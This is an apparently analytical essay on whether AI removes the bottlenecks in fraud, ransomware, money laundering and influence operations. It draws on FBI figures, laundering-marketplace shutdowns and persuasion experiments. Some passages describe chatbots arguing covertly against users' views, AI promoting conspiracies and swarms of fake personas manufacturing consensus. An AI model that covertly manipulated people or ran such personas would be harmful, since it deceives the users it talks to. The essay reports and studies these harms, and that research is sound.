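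Even if training no longer limits the scheme, the workers still need identities that pass a background check. The FBI describes video interviews in which an applicant's lips did not match the voice. An employer who insists on meeting new staff in person would stop many of these applicants, however well they code. AI may also make the jobs less valuable, because if software lets an unqualified person do a developer's work, employers will eventually have less reason to pay a developer's salary for it.

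### What counts as AI-enabled

In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that it labelled AI-related, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. The FBI applies the label if a complaint contains information about AI, so the count depends largely on what victims noticed and mentioned.

| Type of crime | Reported losses, 2025 | Losses in AI-related complaints | Share |
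|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Fake or hijacked business email | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

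The FBI says the gap between the $632 million in investment fraud linked to AI and the total of over $8 billion shows that many victims don't realise AI was involved. The gap alone doesn't show that, because it would be just as wide if most of these scams used no AI. The interviews are better evidence. If every recent insider used ChatGPT daily, AI probably played some part in far more than 7% of these losses. But AI may have only tidied up a sentence, and the victim might have lost the same money without it.

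Interpol's figure for Africa is far higher. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol*, reported that AI-driven crime made up 55% of all digital crime recorded on the continent, and that losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025. Muncaster does not report how Interpol decided which crimes were AI-driven. The gap between 55% in Africa and 2% of American complaints is more likely due to different ways of counting than to African offenders using AI 25 times as much.

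Analytics companies publish more dramatic numbers, which are useful mainly as leads. TRM Labs, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, found in *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) that mentions of AI in scam reports had risen about 25-fold since 2022. About half of the increase came from victims who had used a chatbot to look into a scam they had already encountered. The company estimates that scams actually involving AI grew about 13-fold, but it measures from the year ChatGPT came out, when there were few to count. The estimate also includes scams that use AI as bait, such as fake "AI trading" products, which a fraudster can sell without using any AI.

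Total losses avoid these problems of definition, and they show no obvious break in trend so far. Losses reported to the FBI grew by about 33% in 2024 and 26% in 2025. Losses to investment fraud grew by 44% and then 32%. Growth did speed up for some types of fraud, such as impersonation of officials, where losses nearly doubled in 2025. The totals don't rule out an effect from AI, which might have sustained growth that would otherwise have slowed. They also end in December 2025, before the large improvements in AI during 2026.

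### What cheaper talk runs into

If AI took over all the conversations in the Myanmar division, about 39 of its 300 people would still have work to do. If costs are proportional to headcount and the gang can hire more specialists at the same wage, automating the conversations for free would let it run 7.7 times as much fraud for the same money. The real figure is probably lower because trafficked workers cost less than specialists, so conversation makes up a smaller share of costs than its 87% share of headcount. People who can handle the final stage may also be hard to find. Gressel and colleagues expect gangs to keep using people for that stage because mistakes there are so expensive. A shortage of experts could then limit a business that has relied mostly on routine labour.

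Platforms can also make conversation more expensive again by closing scammers' accounts. Insiders said that the identities they used to open dating and social media profiles often cost $70 to $100. If an $80 identity lasts for 100 conversations before the platform closes the account, it adds $0.80 to each conversation, four times the cost of the AI in the earlier example, and raises the threshold from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000. If the account lasts for only ten conversations, the threshold is about 1 in 240. Closing accounts quickly may work better than scanning what people write. Gressel and colleagues tried three content filters on romance-baiting conversations, and the filters detected none of them, probably because friendly messages look harmless.

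Banks reduce the gain from fraud rather than raise its cost. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze stolen money in 3,900 cases and saved 58% of it, or $679 million. If banks froze the same share of the money in every fraud, the threshold would more than double. But the frozen money equalled only about 3% of the year's reported losses, mostly because victims have to notice and report the fraud very quickly.

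Of the 3,780 people whom the FBI contacted in 2025 because it believed they were losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78% did not know they were being defrauded. The FBI estimates that telling them saved about $226 million. Victims' wariness could therefore limit fraud much more than it does now. Cheap AI might increase that wariness by accident, since people who receive hundreds of false approaches learn to distrust strangers. Romance scammers on the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied were already complaining about this. If wariness cut the number of susceptible people in the earlier example from 1,000 to 100, the fraudster with cheap software would find about 36 victims instead of 818, because each one would be much harder to pick out.

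Herley's calculation also assumes that each fraudster works alone. In the example, one operator with cheap software reaches 818 of the 1,000 people who would pay, which leaves at most 182 for everyone else. A second operator with the same software would mostly approach the same people. Those who have already lost their savings have little left to take, so new fraudsters would increasingly compete for the same money. Some victims still pay twice, and the FBI warns of criminals who offer to recover lost money and then steal more.

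## Getting the money out: payment, laundering and people who take the risk

An offender who has found a victim still has to get the money and keep it. Victims can refuse to pay, banks can reverse transfers or freeze accounts, and police can trace the money to whoever collects it. Expertise helps less here than in a break-in, because the outcome depends on other people's decisions and on accomplices willing to use accounts in their own names.

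### More passwords than thieves could use

US rules limit a consumer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50, and most banks refund the whole amount. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, inferred from these refunds that emptying an account must be hard. If a password were enough to make an irreversible, untraceable transfer, any dishonest customer could send money to themselves, report a theft and collect the refund, and banks could not afford to offer refunds.

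Thieves therefore relied on money mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on for a commission, often believing they have a real job. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief moves $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 and sends on $8,100. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule, so the thief's $8,100 ultimately comes from the mule.

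Money mules were much scarcer than stolen log-ins. Researchers who watched one network of infected computers for ten days found 8,310 bank log-ins, a rate of about 303,000 a year. Most mules handled only one transfer, so using all those log-ins would have taken roughly 300,000 recruits a year. Cisco estimated that there might be as many as 10,000 stolen log-ins for every available mule.

Prices also suggested a glut of log-ins. Sellers offered them for at most about 5% of the account's balance, and often far less. Someone who could empty a $5,000 account would be unlikely to sell access to it for $250. Florêncio and Herley concluded that at least 95% of the value went to whoever could get the money out.

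The price evidence is weaker than it looks. These were asking prices in markets that Florêncio and Herley themselves thought were full of cheats, and they knew of no published study that had observed a completed sale. A low price might mean that mules were scarce, or that most log-ins didn't work. The number of unused passwords is better evidence. The argument also covers only American consumers, although banks often recovered money stolen from small businesses too, including $1.8 million of the $2 million taken from one company.

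If Florêncio and Herley were right, a tool that let thieves steal twice as many passwords would have added almost nothing to their income. They also doubted that making passwords harder to steal would reduce the harm, because thieves already had far more than they could use.

### Three banks

Sellers of counterfeit goods have customers who pay willingly, but they need a bank that will accept card payments. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced this trade from the spam email to the delivered parcel. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam over three months and made more than 100 purchases of medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. The 76 purchases for which they obtained payment details went through only 13 banks. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam.

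An input can come from a few suppliers without being scarce. One company had registered almost 40% of the web addresses in the spam, but a seller could replace an address within minutes for about a dollar. Opening a new merchant account, however, took days or weeks, and the bank would keep part of the seller's revenue as security. Many sellers changed banks over the next four months, but the researchers saw only one bank they had not seen before.

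Brand owners then began pressuring the banks. They bought goods from the sites to find out which bank took the payment, then complained to Visa or Mastercard, which could fine the bank. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales organisations over two years. Whenever an organisation stopped using a merchant account, the researchers recorded what happened to their next purchase from that organisation.

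| Next purchase | After a complaint (48 accounts) | No complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 10% | 36% |
| Went through a different bank | 69% | 45% |
| Failed | 21% | 18% |

Complaints mostly led sellers to switch banks, and the share of purchases that failed hardly changed overall, but the results differed by product. Among software sellers, 6 of 16 purchases failed after a complaint and 8 of 44 without one. Among pharmacies, 4 of 32 failed after a complaint and 26 of 141 without one, so complaints apparently did not stop them from taking payments. These numbers are small, but other evidence supports the contrast. Savage (2013), one of the researchers, reported in a presentation that 90% of the counterfeit software programmes had shut down.

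McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked because it covered every seller and pursued each new account, until no bank wanted the business. Complaints against pharmacies were less thorough, and the pharmacies were richer and better organised. They survived, but changing banks could mean forfeiting more than $1 million in withheld revenue, and some pharmacies screened new customers so strictly that many gave up. According to McCoy (2016), companies processing illicit payments later built systems to detect investigators' purchases.

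Before the complaints, sellers had used the same banks for months and showed little sign of wanting more. They needed banks, but banks probably weren't the binding constraint until the card networks made them scarce. The limit on this kind of crime therefore depends on continued enforcement, and it could loosen again without any change in offenders' skill.

### Cryptocurrency and the laundering markets

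Some software sellers who could no longer take card payments tried Bitcoin, without success. Cryptocurrency has since become a common way for fraud victims to pay, and no bank can reverse the transfer. When the victim of a romance-baiting scam sends cryptocurrency to a fake investment site, the thief needs neither a stolen password nor a mule, because the victim makes the irreversible payment that a mule used to make. This may be one reason people now report losing so much more money to persuasion than to password theft.

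The thief still has to turn the cryptocurrency into money they can safely spend. The analysis company Chainalysis estimated that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it.

Scam compound operators can find launderers on "guarantee" marketplaces, which run mainly on the messaging service Telegram. The marketplaces hold a buyer's payment until the seller has delivered, so criminals who have never met can do business with less fear of being cheated. Florêncio and Herley had thought that the lack of such protection kept underground markets small.

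Closing one of these marketplaces has mostly moved its trade to another. Telegram shut down the largest, Huione Guarantee, in mid-2025. Huione had already bought 30% of a smaller rival, Tudou Guarantee, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Scam Marketplace Tudou Guarantee Shutters Telegram Ops* reported, and Tudou grew quickly. American Banker's *$12 billion crypto scam market Tudou shuts down* reports that Tudou shut down in January 2026, after the arrest and extradition of Chen Zhi, the alleged head of a network of Cambodian scam compounds. Three other platforms each announced that they had acquired it, but much of its trade went to a fourth, Xinbi Guarantee, according to the security company Flare's *The Tudou Succession*.

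The United States imposed sanctions on the Xinbi marketplace on 9 September 2026, following Britain in March. Xinbi had by then processed at least $24 billion since 2022. The authorities also seized its Telegram channels and $52.8 million in cryptocurrency, according to *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026). Xinbi turned over that much every three or four days on average, so losing the channels may have hurt it more than losing the money.

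Offenders evidently had substitutes for Huione and Tudou, but it is too early to say the same about Xinbi. The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026) quotes the founder of the analysis company Elliptic as saying in January that about as many markets were still operating as before. The campaign against counterfeit software succeeded by pursuing every seller at once, whereas these marketplaces have mostly closed one at a time.

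The companies that issue stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency, may be a closer parallel to the card networks. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), by Chainalysis, notes that these companies often freeze funds they learn belong to criminals, which can make stablecoins a poor way to move illicit money. But the volume of laundering suggests that the threat of a freeze has not yet made it hard for the large scam networks to get money laundered.

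### Ransomware victims who refuse

For ransomware gangs, the main difficulty comes earlier, because many victims won't pay. Chainalysis found that 28% of victims paid in 2025, a record low, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Gangs claimed 50% more attacks than the year before, but Chainalysis traced about $820 million in payments. It expects the total to reach $900 million as it identifies more payments.

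Trent (2026), in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop*, describes the $820 million for 2025 as an 8% drop, but that compares an early figure for 2025 with a revised one for 2024. The first figure for 2024 was $813 million, so on a like-for-like basis the total barely changed, and income per claimed attack fell by about a third. Total payments fell more in 2024. Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026) summarises US Treasury data in which reported payments fell by a third that year, to $734 million, while the number of incidents fell by only 2%.

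Some sources find that more victims pay. Trent also gives figures from Verizon and the security company GuidePoint, and SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) gives one from the security company Proofpoint. The table also draws on Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) and *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) by Coveware, which advises extortion victims.

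| Data from | Victims counted | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Coveware, third quarter of 2026 | Its own cases | Just over 20% |
| GuidePoint, third quarter of 2026 | Its own negotiations | Under 21% |
| Chainalysis, 2025 | Ransomware victims | 28% |
| Verizon, 2026 | Ransomware victims among the breaches it examined | 31% |
| Sophos, 2026 | Victims whose data the attackers encrypted | 48% |
| Proofpoint, 2026 | Extorted organisations | 54% |

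Differences between the samples probably explain part of the gap. Coveware and GuidePoint see victims who have hired advisers, and those advisers often recommend against paying. Sophos counts only victims who were locked out of their data, who have the strongest reason to pay. Sophos's 48% is close to the average of the past four years, so the decline may be largely among victims whose data the gang copied but did not lock. In Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), only 15% of those victims paid in the second quarter of 2026.

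A victim who pays a gang not to publish stolen data gets a promise that nobody can check. When police took down the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. That discovery damaged victims' trust, which gangs cannot restore by getting better at hacking.

Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) follows one gang, Cl0p, through five campaigns in which it stole data from many organisations at once. Coveware estimates that close to 25% of victims paid in 2021, close to 20% in early 2023 and about 2.5% a few months later. That last campaign still produced more payments than the one before it, roughly 50 to 75 compared with 20 to 30, because it had 2,000 to 3,000 victims. Coveware recorded no payments in 2024. In 2025 the gang took sensitive data from victims who generally could not tell what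 was missing, and still got one of its weakest responses. By 2024 the gang could still break in but apparently earned very little from it.

Meanwhile, the average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to the crime-prevention firm Darkweb IQ, which described an oversupply of access of limited use. Chainalysis traced about $14 million in 2025 payments to people who sell access, less than 2% of what victims paid in ransoms. This resembles the cheap passwords of 2011, though many gangs break in themselves and buy no access.

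Expertise could still raise gangs' income by helping them break into better-defended companies that can afford to pay more. The median payment that Chainalysis traced rose from $12,738 to $59,565 in 2025, as more gangs focused on larger victims.

By Herley's arithmetic, cheaper labour would also let gangs stay profitable when more victims refuse to pay. If AI cut the labour cost of an attack from $40,000 to $4,000, a gang that collects $400,000 from each paying victim would break even when one victim in a hundred pays, instead of one in ten. Refusals therefore reduce what a gang earns per attack without necessarily reducing the number of attacks.

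As with WannaCry, the damage can far exceed the ransoms. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times the total ransom payments that Chainalysis traced that year. Coveware expects some gangs to go back to encrypting victims' systems, because companies that cannot operate are more likely to pay. A drop in payments to keep stolen data private could therefore lead to more disruption.

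### How much of cash-out is labour

Some of the work of moving stolen money is routine, such as recruiting mules and keeping records, and AI can probably help with both. Thieves recruited mules by offering them plausible jobs, which takes the same kind of conversation as fraud. If the bottleneck in 2011 was finding and persuading recruits, AI should ease it by holding those conversations at little cost.

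But a money mule who lasts for one transfer and then owes the bank thousands of dollars will not move money for thieves again. Florêncio and Herley thought only a small part of the population, probably concentrated among the poorest, could be talked into the role. AI could help thieves reach those people faster, but the supply of new mules would then run out sooner.

Identity checks are another possible opening, because AI can produce convincing documents and faces, but the published evidence is thin. According to The Hacker News, Chainalysis found that sellers of scam technology received at least $375.9 million in 2024, and that sellers of AI services, which help scammers forge identities, had grown by 1,900% a year since 2021. Growth at that rate multiplies revenue by 8,000 in three years, so even if AI services had made up the entire $375.9 million, they would have started from about $47,000.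 The percentage therefore mostly reflects how small the trade was in 2021. It also doesn't separate forged identities that fool a bank from those that fool a victim.

Other parts of cashing out involve hardly any labour. A bank takes days or weeks to approve a merchant account, no matter how good the paperwork is, and can close it after one complaint. Someone also has to risk being caught by the police, and much of a launderer's pay may be compensation for that risk.

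Chinese-language laundering networks grew from a handful of active cryptocurrency wallets to nearly 1,800 in a few years. Marketplaces that let criminals trade with strangers seem a more likely explanation for this growth than AI, although AI may have helped with administration. AI could well make laundering cheaper, but no published study shows that it has increased the amount of money criminals can launder.

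### Crimes that need no payment

The difficulty of cashing out most clearly limited theft from American bank accounts, at least in 2011. It also limits the sale of counterfeit goods when card networks keep up the pressure, and ransomware gangs earn less when victims refuse to pay. Investment fraud seems the least restricted of the profit-driven crimes, because victims make irreversible payments themselves and there are large markets for laundering the proceeds. More labour spent on persuasion could increase losses from investment fraud until fraudsters run short of victims.

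Sabotage, espionage and harassment don't require the offender to get money out. A spy needs the documents, a saboteur needs the system to stop working, and someone who spreads fake sexual images of a former partner wants that person to suffer. Florêncio and Herley suggested that hackers' turn from sport to profit was good news, because banks had centuries of practice at resisting thieves, and getting money out is much harder than "simply smashing things up". By the same reasoning, when AI makes break-ins easier, the extra harm should be more certain from offenders who want damage or secrets than from those who want money.

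## Influence operations: content, reach and changed minds

An influence operation is an attempt to change public opinion or a political outcome while hiding who is behind it. Its operators need an audience, but not a ransom or money mules. The work has four stages. People or software produce the content and run the accounts that post it. The posts must then reach real readers and change what some of them believe or do.

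*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides the last two stages in a similar way, following the political scientist John Zaller. A person has to receive a message and then accept it. The share of people who receive it and the share of those who then accept it multiply, as in Kremer's chain. If an operator targets 100,000 people, 2% of them read the message and 5% of the readers change their minds, the operator changes 100 minds. A writer who is twice as persuasive would change 200, but even one who convinced every reader would change only 2,000.

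### Writers, before and after AI

The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, ran the best-known operation of this kind, which targeted the American election of 2016. According to the US indictment of February 2018, the company employed hundreds of people, and by July 2016 more than 80 of them worked on the team for American audiences. They posted in day and night shifts to match American time zones, and departments for graphics, data analysis and IT supported them. By September 2016 the monthly budget of the wider project, which also covered Russia and other countries, exceeded $1.25 million.

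Much of this was routine labour. But passing as an American also takes fluent English and a sense of what Americans argue about, and people with both were presumably harder to find in St Petersburg. Language models have been able to help with both for years. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared articles by foreign propagandists with articles by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and found that GPT-3 could write highly persuasive text. When a fluent English speaker improved the instructions or selected the best results, GPT-3's articles could be as persuasive as the original propaganda.

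In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet, adopted AI. They examined nearly 23,000 of its articles from before and after the change and found that output had doubled, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. In a survey experiment, the later articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones. Because the study covered a single site with no comparison group, it can't rule out that the operators would have expanded anyway. More importantly, it measured how much the site published, and readership may not have grown as much as output.

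The same network's most successful story needed only one article, because people with large audiences picked it up. The story falsely claimed that Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with American aid, and in December 2023 the BBC reported that members of the US Congress had repeated it.

Cheaper content also helps new firms enter the business. An investigator at Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, told Axios that AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer influence services (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025). AI has not obviously led states to cut their staff. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose reports mentioned 300 people doing this work in a single province, alongside AI models running on local machines. Perhaps the models could not yet replace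 these workers, or perhaps a state with plenty of staff saw no need to replace them.

### How far the posts travelled

In 2020 Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined OpenAI, published the Breakout Scale for judging whether an operation has spread beyond its own accounts. A Category 1 operation stays within one community on one platform. A Category 2 operation either appears on several platforms or spreads to several communities on one platform, and a Category 3 operation does both. An operation reaches Category 4 when mainstream media carry its material, Category 5 when celebrities repeat it, and Category 6 if it provokes a government response or a call for violence.

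OpenAI applied the scale to several operations in 2026. The first row of the table comes from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), and the other rows come from its February report.

| Operation | Audience that OpenAI found | Category |
|---|---|---|
| China-linked accounts criticising American tariffs and technology policy | Little or no visible engagement on most posts | 1 |
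| Content for Rybar, a Russia-linked network | 1.4 million subscribers to its main channel | Top of 3 |
| Campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | A few hundred followers per page, plus articles in regional news outlets | Low 4 |
| Probable Russian campaign about African politics | About 3,000 followers on its largest page, plus articles on African news sites | Low 4 |

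A higher category doesn't necessarily mean more readers. Two campaigns with almost no following rank above Rybar because they got articles into news outlets and Rybar did not. The scale measures only where the material went, so an operation could reach Category 4 without changing anybody's mind.

Rybar's posts come close to a natural experiment on whether content or audience matters more. One user generated seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. The most popular received over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular received 57 views on an account with 827. The posts also differed in wording, but that is unlikely to explain a more than 2,600-fold difference in views.

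Operations that started without followers mostly stayed that way. The Chinese user recorded that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts, or 0.3%, had received over 300 shares or comments. When the same organisation attacked Japan's prime minister, it counted almost 200 of its accounts removed by platforms within days. None of the surviving YouTube videos OpenAI found from the organisation had more than four views. AI makes it easier to replace a lost account, but the replacement starts with no followers.

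Older operations had the same trouble. In 2023 Meta called Doppelganger the largest and most persistent Russian operation it had seen since 2017, but according to CyberScoop, Meta's analysts had not seen real users on the company's platforms do much to spread the operation's fake news sites.

Harassment is different because it only has to reach its target. The Chinese unit also posted abuse at dissidents, filed false complaints to get their accounts closed and spread a fake obituary for one of them. The unit claimed in its reports that some targets had posted less or stopped altogether. OpenAI could not confirm all of this, and several of the targets were still active. But an operation that persuades nobody can still silence people, and more labour, human or artificial, would probably increase this harm.

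Disruption reports may make influence operations look less effective than they are, because they cover only the ones that somebody caught. The Chinese unit seems to have relied mainly on models that OpenAI could not monitor, and OpenAI noticed it because one person used ChatGPT to polish status reports. An operation that passed for genuine opinion might never appear in a report. But people who write status reports for their managers have a strong incentive to exaggerate, so even the 0.3% may be too high.

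### What exposure did in 2016

The Internet Research Agency reached a large audience. Facebook told the US Senate in 2017 that up to 126 million people might have received the agency's posts over two years. It also estimated that these posts made up about one in 23,000 items in Americans' news feeds. Both figures can be accurate, because many people can each see a post once and scroll past it.

Eady and colleagues (2023, Nature Communications) tested whether exposure to Russian posts on Twitter changed anyone's views. They surveyed about 1,500 American users during the 2016 campaign and used the accounts each person followed to work out which Russian posts could have appeared in their feed. Just 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and most of it went to strong Republicans, who had little room to become more favourable to Donald Trump. In the last month of the campaign, the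 average user's feed carried about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The researchers found no measurable relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

The study is limited to Twitter, though the agency was also active on Facebook and Instagram. It doesn't measure the effect of the separate Russian operation that stole and published Democratic emails, which newspapers covered for weeks. A survey of this size also can't rule out very small effects, and fewer than 80,000 votes across three states decided that election. Still, a large effect among the people who saw the most Russian posts should have shown up.

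Researchers have now tested whether a much better persuader would make a large difference, as we would expect if these operations failed because their posts were poor.

### Debaters and canvassers against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell the volunteers which they were talking to.

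The human experts were well placed to persuade people. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to research them and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. The table shows how far each group moved people's views compared with a neutral chat, and how much further AI moved them.

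| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching and spent about eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with it, check how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

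AI's advantage came largely from speed, which let it supply far more facts, or apparent facts, in the same quarter of an hour. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and volunteers were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

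In the fourth experiment, volunteers could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. However, the canvassers had to text strangers, which most of them don't normally do for work, and it is easy to give away £1 that came as a bonus.

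When the researchers contacted volunteers again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. A campaign that wants to change votes would therefore have to reach people shortly before polling day, or keep reaching them.

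Skilled persuasion by text is therefore no longer scarce for anyone with access to a good model. In two experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

### Eight weeks of quiet argument

All these volunteers had agreed to a conversation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion measures the attitudes of participants who have to engage with the message. Outside a study, people can ignore it.

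Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. In standard deviations, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36, a smaller gap of about tenfold.

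The covert chatbot may have done badly because its arguments were too subtle, or because economic policy rarely came up. Either way, the operator's difficulty is that an argument works best when people choose to have it, and a chatbot cannot make them do so. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies.

The American midterm elections of November 2026 offered a rough test with real voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns that experimented with AI texting, mostly to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in which only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to the chatbot. If the campaign had texted 100,000 people and the full 21-point effect had applied to everyone who replied, about 357 people would have changed their minds.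 If 14% of that effect lasted, the share Hackenburg and colleagues found for AI, about 50 would still hold the new view months later. These figures come from different settings, and only a minority of those who replied stayed in the conversation for long, so the true number was probably lower.

Tadepalli also argues that AI persuasion cannot have mattered much because Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and did worse than the polls predicted. This is much weaker evidence, because too many other things affect an election and an advertisement with AI-generated pictures is not a conversation.

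Every campaign can copy the same persuasive chatbot, but voters' attention stays scarce. A voter willing to spend 15 minutes a week discussing politics with strangers would use nearly all of it on one conversation of the kind Hackenburg and colleagues tested. If ten campaigns have equally good chatbots, only one can have that conversation in a given week, and that campaign may only undo what a rival achieved the week before.

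Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, once the cost of reaching people is included, AI could persuade a voter for $48 to $75, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. Making the conversation itself almost free would let the same budget persuade about 1.3 to 2.1 times as many voters. That saving is useful to a campaign but much smaller than the fall in the price of writing.

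The companies that run popular chatbots already have an audience, because hundreds of millions of people talk to their products every week. An effect of one percentage point is small, but across that many users it could matter in a close election. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that whoever decides which positions a model will argue for could gain power. Using a chatbot this way would be very different from filling a room with people running fake accounts, and a shortage of skilled writers has never been what prevented it.

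### Could AI personas find their own audience?

The failures so far mostly involved accounts with no audience. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argued in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Science, 2026) that coordinated groups of AI personas could work differently. According to UBC's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), such personas could join existing online communities, adapt to the responses they get and keep a consistent story going across thousands of accounts. They would not need to build an audience, because those communities already have one.

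Influence operations might not need good arguments. According to the Max Planck Society's *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy*, the main danger is "synthetic consensus", the false impression that most people agree. People judge what is reasonable partly by what others around them seem to think. A reader who would ignore a stranger's essay might be influenced if a dozen familiar members of a gardening forum seemed to agree with it.

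If this works, AI would relieve a shortage of patient labour. Spending an hour a day in each of 1,000 communities would take 125 people working eight-hour shifts, more than the Internet Research Agency's entire American team in July 2016. Hardly any operator could have afforded that many staff to reach a few thousand readers, but software makes the same work cheap.

The opposing view is that the supply of misinformation was never the main limit. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that people who want misinformation can already find plenty of it, so producing more has little effect unless demand also grows. Simon still thinks making content persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention or changing a view they already hold.

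The argument about demand is convincing for fake news sites, which readers have to choose, but less so for personas, which people encounter without choosing to. Trust is probably the more serious obstacle. Two Russian operations that OpenAI exposed in 2026 put a lot of effort into looking respectable. One built a false think tank with a website full of copied academic work, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that it seemed to have reached relatively small audiences. The other, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, set up a research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre recruited local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and that much of what it published was their own research.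 The operators could generate unlimited text but still recruited real researchers, presumably because real work is more believable.

An operation's reach would also grow faster if the people it misled passed its message on. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and later corrections reversed the increase. Participants then wrote mock social media posts. Hearing the case against the theory changed these posts considerably, but hearing the case for it had little effect on them. If real posts follow the same pattern, people misled by an operation will seldom spread its message.

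People may become more suspicious as personas become common. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which a simple label made little difference, but a card revealing the chatbot's persuasive purpose and instructions weakened the chatbot's effect on all 60 policy issues tested. Covert operators will not provide such a card, but people may come to suspect any friendly stranger, as romance scammers have already found, and respond much as if they had seen the card.

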